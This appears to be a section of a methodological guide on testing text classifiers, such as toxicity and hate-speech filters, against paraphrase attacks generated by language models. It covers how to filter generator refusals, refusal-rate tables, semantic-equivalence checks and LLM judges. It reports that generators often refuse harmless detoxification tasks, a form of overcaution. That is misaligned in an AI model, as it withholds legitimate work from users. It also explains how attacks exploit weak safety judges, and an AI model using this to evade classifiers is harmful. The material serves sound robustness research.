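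A judge also needs written rules for borderline cases. The judge in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* can label a reply "ambiguous" as well as "comply" or "refuse". A reply that only asks for the missing text, for example, is ambiguous, and in a paraphrase test it usually means the script sent an empty field. *Think Before Refusal* points out that the judge may itself refuse to handle an offensive text. The script should therefore treat any answer from the judge other than a clear yes or no as undecided and pass it to a person.

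All these accuracy figures come from test sets with many refusals. When refusals are rare, a larger share of the flagged replies will be false alarms. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, the trained judge caught 87 of 94 refusals but wrongly flagged 13 of the 106 other replies. At the same error rates, if 30 of 1,000 replies were refusals, the judge would catch about 28 of them and wrongly flag about 119 good rewrites. The phrase list would wrongly flag about 37, but it would miss 13 of the 30 refusals, and each of those could become a false success.

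### How often generators refuse

The share of replies that a tester loses depends heavily on the task.

| Task | Generator | Share of replies lost |
|---|---|---|
| Turning an argument on a contested topic into a post | Nine models | 0.1% to 1.1% |
| Improving a post on a contested topic | The same nine models | 0.3% to 8.9% |
| Removing the toxicity from a toxic text | Nine models | 2.7% to 32.5% |
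| Removing the hate from hate speech | GPT-4o mini | 34.5% |
| Writing a toxic version of a sentence from ImplicitHate | Vicuna-13B | 0.4% |
| Writing a toxic version of a sentence from ToxiGen | Vicuna-13B | 11.6% |

The first two rows come from Tsirtsis and colleagues, whose texts were mostly inoffensive. On the improvement task, eight of their nine models refused less than 2% of the time, including the only proprietary model, gpt-5.6-luna, which refused 0.45% of the time. The ninth, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, refused 8.9% of the time.

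Im and colleagues measured the rates in the third row on three English datasets, after removing the neutral texts. Their prompt asked the model to remove the toxicity and keep the meaning, so the models were refusing a task meant to reduce harm. Even a single model's rates varied greatly between datasets. Mixtral refused 3.7% of the texts in ParaDetox, the lowest rate there, but 32.5% of those in HateXplain, the highest rate in the study. Im and colleagues think this is likely because HateXplain contains many names of social groups. Gemma 2 9B refused more than 40% of Spanish texts.

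Gemma 3 27B, which appears in both studies, refused 0.84% of the posts it was supposed to improve and 20.1% of the ParaDetox texts. Some of the difference is because the ParaDetox texts are more offensive, but the studies also define refusal differently. Im and colleagues count moral advice as a refusal, while the judge in the other study doesn't count moralizing if the text could be a post.

The lowest rates in the third row are also uncertain. Im and colleagues used Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, to detect the refusals. They checked 100 outputs that Phi-4 had flagged and 100 that it had not, and it agreed with the human consensus on 87% of them. The 26 disagreements could be missed refusals or outputs wrongly flagged as refusals. If Phi-4 missed three refusals per 100 unflagged outputs, a measured rate of 2.7% would mean a true rate of nearly 6%.

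The highest refusal rate in the table, 34.5%, is from *LLM in the Loop* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o mini was asked to rewrite 11,905 hateful posts without the hate, and at first it refused 4,103 of them. Im and colleagues found a rate of only 11.8% for the same model on HateXplain, but they included posts that were merely offensive, while Yuan and colleagues used only those labeled as hate speech. The prompts also differed. A tester planning an experiment on hate speech should allow for losing a third of the texts.

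Vicuna-13B produced valid toxic versions for 88.4% of the ToxiGen sentences and 99.57% of the ImplicitHate ones. It produced valid non-toxic versions for 100% of the sentences in both datasets. The failures include refusals, blank replies and irrelevant replies. Wang and colleagues had already ruled out two Llama models for refusing too often, so these figures describe an unusually compliant generator.

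They attribute the difference between the datasets to ToxiGen's more explicit and aggressive toxic content. The average toxicity scores they report, 0.33 for ToxiGen and 0.41 for ImplicitHate, do not clearly support this, although a smaller share of ToxiGen is toxic, which lowers its average.

*HateBench* (2025) reports no refusals during its paraphrase attack on hate speech detectors, but the absence of refusals does not make the paraphrases valid. Becker and colleagues later repeated the attack with newer models. In one of their tests, the average similarity score between paraphrases and originals was below 0.5 for all three classifiers, about 0.1 lower than in the original study.

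Most of the tasks behind these rates ask for a milder text, but a test of a toxicity filter needs variants that stay toxic, and generators may refuse that request more often. Most of the models with high rates are also old by late-2026 standards. The tester therefore has to measure the rate for the actual generator, prompt and dataset.

### The bias ratio

Refusals are more common for certain kinds of text, so the originals that still have variants after refusals are removed are no longer typical of the full set. If refusals were random, removing them would only make the sample smaller.

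Im and colleagues measure this with a bias ratio. For a category c, such as texts that mention a nationality, it is

R = (share of c among the refused texts) / (share of c among all texts).

A ratio of 1 means that the category accounts for as many refusals as expected from its size. The ratio also equals the category's refusal rate divided by the overall refusal rate, so a ratio of 1.5 means that the generator refuses these texts one and a half times as often as texts in general.

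Averaged over the nine models and three English datasets, these were the highest and lowest ratios:

| Category | Average bias ratio | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 1.63 | 1.22 to 1.94 |
| Religion | 1.49 | 1.15 to 1.81 |
| Political ideologies | 1.36 | 1.11 to 1.52 |
| Ability | 0.99 | 0.95 to 1.01 |
| Body type | 0.96 | 0.89 to 1.05 |
| Gender and sex | 0.81 | 0.73 to 0.90 |

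A dataset of 1,000 hateful posts might include 200 that target a nationality and 200 that target women, with each post in only one category. If the generator refuses 20% of all the posts, the average ratios imply that it refuses about 33% of the posts about nationality (0.20 × 1.63) and 16% of those about women (0.20 × 0.81). That leaves 135 posts about nationality and 168 about women. With an overall refusal rate of 3%, the same ratios would leave 190 and 195, so the bias matters mainly when refusals are common.

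The pattern also depends on the generator. For sexual orientation, the ratio was 1.43 with GPT-4o mini but 0.70 with Mixtral. Two testers who start with the same posts but use different generators can therefore test the classifier on different mixtures of texts. Phi-4 both detected the refusals and assigned the categories, so the exact ratios are somewhat uncertain, but the ratios for nationality, religion and political ideologies were above 1 for every model.

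Refused texts were also generally more toxic. In one dataset, the average toxicity score was 0.84, and the texts each model refused had a higher average, except for Mistral, where it was almost the same. Swear words had less influence, appearing in only about half of the refused texts in that dataset and about a fifth of those in HateXplain. Text length and grammatical complexity made no consistent difference.

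The missing texts can make a classifier look either weaker or stronger than it is. Many classifiers probably give the most toxic posts very high scores, which makes those posts hard to disguise. If the generator refuses them, the remaining posts lie closer to the threshold, and the success rate among them exaggerates the risk. If instead the classifier is weak on posts about nationality and the generator refuses many of these, the test understates the risk. The tester can see which way the sample has shifted by comparing the originals that have variants with those that don't, both by category and by the victim classifier's score on the original. This takes no extra queries if the tester has saved the scores. How to count the missing originals in the success rate is a separate decision.

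### From cheap filters to expensive ones

It makes sense to run the cheapest tests first, so that the expensive ones have fewer replies to process. GPT-4o was the most accurate detector in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, for example, but the study had about 20,000 replies to check and used the trained judge instead because of the cost. A reasonable order is:

1. Read the technical information that comes with each reply, such as error codes and whether the model stopped because it had reached the length limit.
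2. Cut introductory phrases, labels and surrounding quotation marks.
3. Run the simple text checks for empty replies, placeholders, copies, repetition, unexpected scripts and identical replies to different originals. Also flag any reply that is much shorter or longer than its original.
4. Apply a phrase list, but only to flag replies for a closer look.
5. Run a trained refusal classifier on everything that remains.
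6. Give an LLM judge the replies that the phrase list or the classifier flagged, along with every reply that changes the victim classifier's label.
7. Have a person read the cases that the judge leaves undecided.

The tester should cut any text around the rewrite before running the text checks, because an introductory phrase can hide other failures. If the output is "Here is a paraphrase:" followed by an exact copy of the original, a check for identical text could miss the copy. Asking the generator to begin its rewrite with a fixed label makes the cutting more reliable. Tsirtsis and colleagues use the label "Final post:". The tester should cut only text outside the rewrite, because improving the rewrite itself would make the attack partly the tester's own work.

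The first five steps can run before any text is sent to the victim classifier, which saves queries. The judge has to run after the classifier because, among other things, it checks the replies that change the label, which are the only ones that can become false successes. In an automatic search, the judge should run before the search stops, so the search can continue if the label changed only because of a refusal.

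Technical failures are worth retrying. A truncated reply, for example, doesn't show how the classifier would handle a complete paraphrase. The retry should replace the broken reply rather than count as an extra attempt, and the retry limit should be the same for every original. Otherwise, the originals with the most failures would get the most attempts.

When the generator refuses a request, the tester should record the refusal, drop the reply and keep the original on the list as one that this generator did not cover. Repeating the request gains little. Yuan and colleagues tried their 4,103 refused posts again with a different prompt and obtained rewrites for only 474, or 12%. They dropped the other 3,629, reasoning that these posts might be meaningless or impossible to rewrite without the toxicity. That may be acceptable for building a training set, but in a robustness test the dropped posts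 may be the ones that matter most. The tester can still use a word-substitution attack to test the classifier on refused posts, as long as those results are reported separately.

The tester should save every raw reply with the reason for its removal. If an audit later reveals a fault in the filter, the tester can fix and rerun it without generating new texts.

### Auditing the filter

An audit compares the filter's decisions with people's on a sample of replies. Two people should label the sample independently, without seeing the filter's decisions, and follow written rules for borderline cases such as partial refusals. Their agreement indicates how clear the rules are. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, the two annotators agreed on 90.5% of the replies, and in the study by Im and colleagues on 94.5%.

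Raw agreement can be misleading when refusals are rare. If 3% of the replies are refusals, a filter that never flags anything agrees with the human labels 97% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The useless filter has a kappa of 0. Phi-4 flagged half of the outputs in its audit, so chance agreement was about 50%. Its 87% agreement with the human consensus therefore gives a kappa of (0.87 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.74.

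A random sample of a few hundred replies may contain hardly any refusals, so it is better to sample flagged and unflagged replies separately, as Im and colleagues did. The results then have to be scaled up to the full set. Suppose a filter flags 500 of 10,000 replies, and the tester reads 100 flagged and 100 unflagged ones. The tester finds that 90 of the flagged replies and 2 of the unflagged ones are refusals or corrupted outputs. Before scaling, the filter was right on 188 of the 200 replies, or 94%.

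An estimated 450 of the 500 flagged replies (90%) and 190 of the 9,500 unflagged replies (2%) are bad, so the filter has caught only about 70% of the bad replies. This figure is very uncertain, because the 2% estimate comes from two bad replies in a sample of 100, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. The filter could have missed 20 bad replies or more than 600, so most of the reading should go into the unflagged group. If a person reads 300 unflagged replies and finds no bad ones, the true rate in that group is probably below 1%.

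The audit should also record which kinds of reply the filter gets wrong. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) describes an audit of a related tool, which detects when a model declines to answer a question for lack of information. The human majority identified 33 such cases in 100 replies. The tool flagged 43 replies, including 30 of those 33, so 13 of its flags were wrong. Most of the wrong flags were on replies in which the model expressed doubts at length and then gave a definite answer. A refusal detector could likewise flag a good paraphrase that comes with a warning. If the audit finds many such cases, the tester can change the judge's instructions and check them on a new sample, since the old one no longer gives a fair estimate.

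The unflagged replies that changed the victim classifier's label deserve the closest attention, because the script will otherwise count all of them as successes. There are often few enough to read in full. A person can read 60 in under an hour and remove any refusals from the success count.

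## Checking that the meaning was kept

After the tester removes refusals and corrupted outputs, some of the remaining paraphrases still don't mean the same thing as the originals. How strictly the tester checks for this can affect the result more than the choice of attack does. Morris and colleagues showed this for word substitution. They kept TextFooler's search method but tightened its constraints, and its success rate on long film reviews fell from 85.0% to 13.9%.

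### How a stricter filter changed TextFooler's results

Morris and colleagues first measured how well two published attacks, TextFooler and the genetic-algorithm attack by Alzantot and colleagues, preserved meaning. For each combination of attack and dataset, they drew 100 successful variants and collected ten ratings of each from crowd workers. The workers saw the original and the variant side by side and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

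TextFooler's variants had an average rating of 3.28, close to "not sure", and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70. Both are well below 4, or "agree", the minimum average rating the researchers proposed for a variant to count as preserving the meaning. In one successful attack, TextFooler changed the description of a film from "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable", and the classifier's prediction switched from negative to positive.

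The variants also had grammatical problems. According to LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, 50% of TextFooler's variants and 32% of the genetic attack's had more errors than their originals. Many were errors that people seldom make. For example, the wrong verb form after a word like "can't", as in "can't compares", appeared 25 times in 3,115 originals and 328 times in their variants.

The researchers then built a stricter version of TextFooler. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its substitute from 0.5 to 0.9, required a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 between the original and altered texts, and rejected any change that added a grammatical error according to LanguageTool. The table compares how the two versions performed against BERT classifiers.

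| Texts | Meaning rating, original version | Meaning rating, strict version | Success rate, original version | Success rate, strict version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

On two sets of sentence pairs, which nobody rated, the success rate fell from about 95% to 7.2% and 14.8%.

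Morris and colleagues conclude that these classifiers are fairly robust to synonym substitution when the substitutions must preserve meaning and grammar. The experiment supports this only in part. A strict filter removes invalid variants, but it also removes some valid ones, and nobody rated the variants that the new filter rejected. The true rate of valid successes probably lies between the two figures for each dataset. The strict version was also imperfect, since its Yelp variants averaged slightly less than 4.

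To find out which constraint mattered most, the researchers removed one at a time from the strict version:

| Constraints | Long film reviews | Business reviews | Short film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| No grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| No sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| No word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |

The word threshold had by far the largest effect. Without it, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of the long reviews, slightly more than the original TextFooler, although every variant still had a sentence similarity of at least 0.98. A long review has about 215 words, so replacing a few of them barely changes the embedding of the whole text. Similarity alone is therefore a weak filter for long texts, even if the threshold looks strict. A language model's rewrite has no list of word pairs to check, so testers need another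 way to compare its details closely with the original.

The same study also resolved a dispute about search methods. Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had for their genetic attack, which made TextFooler's greedy search look better. But TextFooler also had looser constraints. Morris and colleagues ran both searches with the same constraints on 1,000 short film reviews:

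| Constraints | Search | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | Greedy | 91.1% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 3,226 |
| Strict | Greedy | 10.6% | 27 |
| Strict | Genetic | 12.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic search was slightly more successful under both sets of constraints but needed at least 40 times as many queries. Changing the constraints shifted the success rate by more than 80 percentage points, compared with less than 4 for changing the search.

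Strict constraints also produce far fewer adversarial examples. The original TextFooler produced 7,382 from 9,595 training reviews, while the strict version produced only 825. Adding either set to the training data did not significantly change how well the classifier withstood the two attacks.

### Counting changed words

The simplest automatic check is the word-modification rate, the share of words that differ between the original and the variant. Like other measures of overlap, it is a poor measure of meaning. Deleting "never" from a 20-word review changes only 5% of the words but can reverse the review's verdict.

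A percentage limit also treats short and long texts differently. Xu and colleagues allow PromptAttack to change at most 15% of the words when it edits characters or single words. Under that rule, it can change up to 30 words in a 200-word text but none in a text of fewer than seven words.

### BERTScore

BERTScore compares two texts word by word, using embeddings that depend on each word's context. It matches every word with the most similar word in the other text. Write v₁ to vₗ for the embeddings of the l words of the original x, and v′₁ to v′ₘ for those of the m words of the variant x′, all scaled to length 1. Then

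p = (1/l) Σᵢ maxⱼ (vᵢ · v′ⱼ)

q = (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ (vᵢ · v′ⱼ)

BERTScore = 2pq / (p + q).

The first average, p, falls if part of the original has no counterpart in the variant, and the second, q, falls if the variant contains something the original lacks. The formula then takes their harmonic mean, which is closer to the smaller value.

Suppose an attack changes "Good film" to "Truly fine movie", and use invented similarities of 0.90 between "good" and "fine", 0.94 between "film" and "movie", and 0.70 between "truly" and its best match. Then p = (0.90 + 0.94)/2 = 0.92 and q = (0.90 + 0.94 + 0.70)/3 ≈ 0.85, which gives a BERTScore of about 0.88.

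BERTScore handles synonyms better than a count of changed words does, and it can match words that have moved. However, it averages over all the words, so one change that alters the meaning of a long text has little effect on the score.

### PromptAttack's fidelity filter

Xu and colleagues combine these two measures in what they call a fidelity filter. With h_word for the word-modification rate, h_BERT for BERTScore, and τ₁ and τ₂ for the two thresholds, the filter is

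g(x, x′) = x + (x′ − x) · 1[h_word(x, x′) ≤ τ₁ and h_BERT(x, x′) ≥ τ₂].

The bracket with the 1 in front equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The formula is shorthand, since texts cannot be added and subtracted. It means that the filter returns the variant x′ if it meets both conditions and the original text x otherwise.

Returning the original when a paraphrase is rejected keeps the failed attempt in the calculation. The attack success rate covers only originals that the classifier gets right, so a returned original normally counts as a failure. Deleting the pair instead would reduce the number of attacked texts and could raise the success rate. If the classifier's answers vary from run to run, it is safer to record a rejected paraphrase as a failure than to submit the original again.

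For instructions that ask for a paraphrase or a new sentence structure, Xu and colleagues set τ₁ to 100%, which removes the limit on changed words and leaves BERTScore as the only check. For each task, they set τ₂ to the average BERTScore of that task's examples in AdvGLUE, the earlier benchmark. This gave thresholds between 0.924 and 0.938, so "Truly fine movie", which scores 0.88, would fail.

This is a convenient way to choose a threshold, but the threshold isn't directly tied to whether a reader would accept the variant. Because it is an average, many of AdvGLUE's own examples must also fall below it.

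PromptAttack's success rates were much lower with the filter. On film review sentences, its success rate against GPT-3.5 was 75.2% with the filter and 94.1% without it. Against Llama2-7B, the rates were 48.4% and 99.9%. The researchers regard the unfiltered rates as meaningless.

### Why a negation can score as highly similar

Embedding similarity is the most common automatic check of meaning, but it has a known weakness with negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a long sentence saying that additional funding "may be available" for a grant program with a version saying that the funding "may very well be available". The cosine similarity between their embeddings from the SONAR model is 0.96. Negating one of the two sentences raises the similarity to 0.98.

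No single threshold can accept the harmless change and reject the negation in this example. A minimum of 0.95 accepts both pairs, and a minimum of 0.97 accepts the negation but rejects the harmless change.

A small invented embedding shows how this can happen. Suppose the first entry represents the topic of a sentence, the second its style, and the third whether the statement is affirmed or denied. Let the original be a = (9, 3, 1), its negation b = (9, 3, −1), and a faithful paraphrase in a different style c = (7, 5, 1). Then

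cos(a, b) = (81 + 9 − 1) / 91 ≈ 0.98

cos(a, c) = (63 + 15 + 1) / (√91 × √75) ≈ 0.96.

The negation reverses the sign of the third entry, which contributes little to the total. The paraphrase does not change the third entry but changes the larger ones. The entries of real embeddings are seldom this easy to interpret, but the arithmetic is the same.

*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) traces the problem partly to how researchers define similarity. Similarity benchmarks usually define it mainly by topic and leave out negation, so "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" count as similar.

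Embeddings can also reflect properties unrelated to meaning. In *SPARTA*, Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) examined SONAR's embeddings of 790 short texts and found that one of the 768 entries had a correlation of −0.956 with text length. Two texts that mean the same may therefore seem less similar if one is much shorter.

A tester can catch many reversals of meaning by separately comparing negations, numbers and names. A program lists the negative words in each text, including "hardly", "without" and "fails", and flags the pair if the lists differ. Some flagged pairs will be valid, because a paraphrase can replace "not expensive" with "cheap". Flagged pairs should therefore get a closer check instead of being rejected.

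### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two texts that entail each other make the same claims, which is a much more direct test of equivalence than a similarity score. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, use this definition:

Eq(x, x′) = Entail(x ⇒ x′) and Entail(x′ ⇒ x).

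Entailment must hold in both directions. "The moderators banned three users on Monday" entails "The moderators banned some users", but the second sentence does not entail the first because it omits the number and the day. If a rewrite adds a detail, the original does not entail the rewrite. Entailment usually fails in one direction when a rewrite softens the original, too. "This film is dreadful" entails "This film is not very good", but the reverse does not hold because a film can be not very good without being dreadful.

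A program can test entailment with a classifier trained for the purpose or with an LLM judge. Entailment works best for factual claims. It is harder to apply to insults, jokes and commands, which are not simply true or false. Applied strictly, it also rules out a long paraphrase that omits one trivial detail, so the tester has to decide in advance which omissions matter.

Sharma and colleagues attacked language models that answer questions from a supplied passage. Their attacks reword the question and succeed if the answer is no longer faithful to the passage. Their word-replacement attacks used cosine similarity during the search and applied an entailment check only to the results, because checking thousands of candidates for entailment would have required too much computation.

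This showed how many variants that pass a similarity threshold also pass a stricter entailment check. The comparison covered six cosine thresholds from 0.75 to 0.99 on two small models. At every threshold up to 0.95, the attack seemed to succeed on at least 92% of the questions, but the entailment check rejected 85% to 100% of those successes. Even at 0.99, it rejected 60% for one model and 67% for the other. The percentages suggest that each test had only about 12 to 15 questions, so small differences between thresholds mean little, but the high rejection rate at every threshold is much harder to attribute to chance.

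### Grammar checks

A grammar checker should compare the number of errors in the original and the paraphrase, because many originals contain errors. A rule requiring perfect grammar would reject faithful paraphrases of carelessly written posts.

The grammar check also needs text with normal capitalization and spacing. The short film reviews that Morris and colleagues used are entirely in lower case with spaces around the punctuation, which makes them hard for a rule-based checker to analyze. Their ablation suggests that the grammar check adds little once the meaning constraints are strict. It will probably add even less for text written by language models, which rarely make grammatical errors.

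### Why thresholds do not carry over

The similarity thresholds in these studies look like points on a single scale of strictness, but they come from different embedding models.

| Source of the threshold | Embedding model | Minimum cosine | Kind of variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler in TextAttack | Universal Sentence Encoder | About 0.88 | Word replacement |
| Morris and colleagues | BERT trained on sentence similarity | 0.98 | Word replacement |
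| Zinkovich and colleagues | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.825 | Mostly whole rewrites |
| Sharma and colleagues | Sentence-BERT | 0.99 | Word replacement |

Embedding models distribute their scores differently. One may give unrelated sentences a cosine similarity of 0.1 and another 0.6, so a score of 0.85 can be strong evidence of similarity from the first model and weak evidence from the second. If a tester replaces the embedding model and keeps the threshold, the filter may accept nearly every paraphrase or almost none.

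The right threshold also depends on how the text was changed. Morris and colleagues chose 0.98 for attacks that replaced a few words. Paraphrases in which a language model has reordered the sentence and changed its vocabulary may seldom score that high, even when they keep the meaning. Applying the same threshold to them could therefore discard most good paraphrases while keeping near-copies with a negation added.

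Some attacks set a maximum distance between word embeddings instead of a minimum cosine. These limits can be converted exactly if the embeddings u and v have length 1, because

|u − v|² = |u|² + |v|² − 2(u · v) = 2 − 2 cos(u, v).

A minimum cosine of 0.9 is thus the same as a maximum distance of √0.2, or about 0.45. The conversion works only within one embedding model.

### How accurate LLM judges are

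An LLM judge can compare details that a similarity score averages away, but it also accepts many bad paraphrases. The most detailed evidence comes from Zinkovich and colleagues, who attacked image-segmentation models. Such a model receives a picture and a request, such as "the youngest person", and marks the matching part of the picture. The attack rewords the request. These models are very different from text classifiers, but the judge still has to decide whether the new text means the same as the old one.

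The researchers labeled 310 pairs of requests by hand and discussed the doubtful cases. They then compared several judges' decisions with these labels. Precision is the share of variants accepted by the judge that were valid, and recall is the share of valid variants that the judge accepted.

| Judge | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Simple yes-or-no prompt | 0.48 | 0.96 |
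| Qwen3-32B | Five-point scale with every score defined, ten examples | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | Five-point scale with only 1 and 5 defined, ten examples | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-32B | The same, plus rules and a cosine threshold | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | Simple yes-or-no prompt | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | The same, plus rules and a cosine threshold | 0.80 | 0.60 |

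On the five-point scales, only a score of 5 counted as valid. The rules rejected variants that changed the capitalization or the final punctuation. The cosine threshold was 0.825.

The percentages imply that about 111 of the 310 pairs were valid. With the simple prompt, Qwen3 accepted about 223 pairs, of which 107 were valid. With the best prompt and both filters, it accepted about 140, of which 94 were valid, so about a third of the accepted variants were still invalid.

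Part of the problem was paraphrases that read like riddles. One attack replaced "the sauce" with a description of a somewhat fluid component spread over the plate that was "neither the main ingredient nor the garnish". The judges tended to accept such texts because the description does fit a sauce. But it could equally mean oil or dressing, and a reader would have to work out what was being asked. The cosine threshold helped because these long descriptions were far from the short originals.

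Zinkovich and colleagues chose the fourth setup in the table because it had the highest F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), 0.749. A tester who mainly wants to avoid false successes might prefer the last setup. It misses more valid variants, but only about one in five of the variants it accepts is invalid.

These figures may not apply to other tests. The sample was deliberately difficult. It included 210 pairs that a judge had already given the top score, and in 60 of these the variant was more than twice as long as the original. Some of the apparent errors concerned capital letters or a missing period, which would not affect the meaning in most classification tasks. On the other hand, the researchers chose the cosine threshold using the same 310 pairs they used to measure accuracy, which tends to make the filtered results look better than they would on new data.

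Sharma and colleagues obtained better results with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as the judge. They prompted it to imagine being an expert in the question's subject. The original question and its paraphrase count as equivalent only if each entails the other, the paraphrase leaves out no key information and adds nothing irrelevant, and both have the same correct answer. Two people applied the same criteria to 150 examples. Against their labels, the judge's precision was 0.82 and 0.89, and its recall was 0.88 and 0.81.

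Cohen's kappa was 0.68 between the judge and one annotator, 0.64 between the judge and the other, and 0.63 between the two annotators. The judge therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. That is probably the best agreement to expect from a judge under these criteria, but the annotators' disagreements also show that equivalence is hard to determine, even for people with written instructions.

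Some of the published examples look like mistakes by the judge. In one, a question about the "initial suspected cause" of an earthquake became a question about the "leading theory". In the passage, experts first suspected one fault and the weather agency later blamed another, so the two questions can have different answers. In another example, the "total number of shares" became the "total number per share". A victim that answers these variants differently from the originals has not necessarily made an error.

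### Judges under pressure from an attack

A judge that does well on a random sample may do much worse on the variants that an attack selects. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a severe case of this among judges that decide whether a chatbot's output is harmful. The researchers attacked four open models and had people label more than 6,000 outputs that one judge had flagged as harmful. People considered only about 22% harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four other judges did only slightly better than chance.

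The study does not show that judges of equivalence are equally bad, because it tested judges of harmfulness and missed most of the easy cases by having people label only outputs that a judge had flagged. But flagged outputs are the ones that count as successful attacks, so errors among them inflate the success rate.

The study also shows that more attempts can make this worse. One attack samples up to 10,000 outputs per request, which gives it many chances to find one that the judge wrongly flags. In one comparison, this attack appeared to be the strongest, but it came last once the researchers accounted for the judge's false alarms.

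The more paraphrases an attack tries, the more likely the judge is to wrongly accept one that changes the meaning. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of such invalid paraphrases, and an attack on one review produces ten of them that also change the classifier's prediction. If the judge's errors were independent, it would accept at least one of the ten about 65% of the time. Correlated errors would lower that figure, but it could still be far above 10%. An attack that uses the judge's answers to improve its next attempt may find an invalid paraphrase that the judge accepts even faster.

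Adding more judges is only a partial solution. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. A better precaution is to use one judge during the search and a different one for the final check, and then have people read a sample of the variants that both accepted. The final judge should see the two texts without being told that the variant fooled the classifier.

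### Setting a threshold from human ratings

A threshold should come from ratings of variants like those in the test, with the same generator, the same kind of text and the same embedding model. Morris and colleagues first showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. From the answers, they chose a word threshold of 0.9. They then generated variants with sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, in steps of 0.01, and collected ten ratings for each of 100 variants per threshold. At 0.98, the raters on average agreed that the meaning was preserved.

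An average can hide many bad variants, since a group with ratings of 5 and 3 in equal numbers also averages 4. It is more informative to decide for each variant whether it is valid and then calculate precision and recall at several thresholds. Here is an invented example with 200 rated variants, of which 100 are valid:

| Minimum cosine | Accepted | Valid among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
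| 0.80 | 140 | 90 | 64% | 90% |
| 0.85 | 100 | 75 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.90 | 50 | 43 | 86% | 43% |

The first two thresholds have the same F1 score, 0.75, so F1 can't be used to choose between them. If every accepted variant will count as a success without further checks, the tester needs high precision and should choose 0.90, or decide that cosine similarity alone is not enough. If an LLM judge or a person will read the accepted variants, 0.80 is better because it loses few valid ones. Zinkovich and colleagues faced a similar tie between 0.8 and 0.825 and chose the higher threshold for its precision.

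The sample should include variants from the whole range of scores, with extra ones near the likely threshold. It should also include enough variants that changed the classifier's prediction. After fixing the threshold, the tester should measure its precision on newly rated variants.

### Wording the question

People's answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Morris and colleagues warn against asking how similar two texts are, though earlier studies commonly asked this and a ready-made questionnaire for crowd workers uses it as the standard wording. Two sentences that differ in one word look similar even if that word reverses the meaning, so this question favors word-substitution attacks. It is better to ask whether the changes preserve the original meaning.

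For classification tests, the instructions should also define what counts as a change of meaning. A rater needs to know whether "annoying" is an acceptable substitute for "infuriating", or whether a summary may leave out an example. Without such rules, raters will apply their own. In the study by Morris and colleagues, only about five of the ten raters on average chose the most common answer on the five-point scale, although some of the others may have chosen a neighboring one.

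Several practical details improve the ratings. The researchers showed the two texts in random order and highlighted the differences. Highlighting is useful when a few words have changed, but less so when nearly the whole sentence has. The researchers also recommend mixing in easy pairs with known answers, such as an exact copy and an obvious reversal of meaning, and discarding the work of raters who get these wrong. An LLM judge's agreement with the raters is easier to interpret if the tester gives the judge the same instructions.

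### Whether the text looks altered

A single rating for overall quality would mix up changes in meaning with strange wording, and a variant can have either problem without the other. "Payne has fabricated a sumptuous canvas" sounds odd but roughly preserves the praise in "payne has created a beautiful canvas". "Always watchable yet just memorable" would not surprise many readers, even though its meaning has changed from the original.

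To test for suspicion, Morris and colleagues showed people a shuffled mix of original and altered film reviews, one at a time, and asked whether each was real or computer-altered. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. With TextFooler's variants, raters were right 69.2% of the time. They identified 570 of 1,000 altered reviews but also called 186 of 1,000 originals altered. With the strict version, their accuracy fell to 58.8%, so the constraints on meaning and grammar also made the changes harder to notice.

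Raters who judge whether a text looks suspicious should see only one version of it, because someone who has just compared the original with the variant already knows what changed. The same person should therefore not judge both the meaning and the suspiciousness of a pair.

The votes varied a lot from text to text. Tonni and colleagues point out that all ten raters thought a human wrote the original sentence about Payne, while six of ten thought a computer had altered the TextFooler version. For another altered review, the vote was five to five. They therefore collected graded ratings of the output of four attacks and trained a model to predict those ratings. Using the predicted score in an attack helped it produce less suspicious texts.

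Language models usually write fluently, but their rewrites can still look out of place. One earlier attack changed the style of texts, for instance by rewriting a social media post in biblical language. As Tonni and colleagues note, nobody would post such a text on a review site. Since not every attacker needs to avoid suspicion, the tester should report separately whether a paraphrase looks out of place. Otherwise, the results would omit a classifier's failures on faithful but awkward paraphrases.

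## Checking that the correct label was kept

A variant can keep its label even when it loses its meaning. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, 378 people judged reviews altered by nine word-replacement attacks. For one attack, called Kuleshov after its first author, they gave meaning preservation an average rating of 2.09 on a scale from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"), but they still gave 86.8% of its variants the original label.

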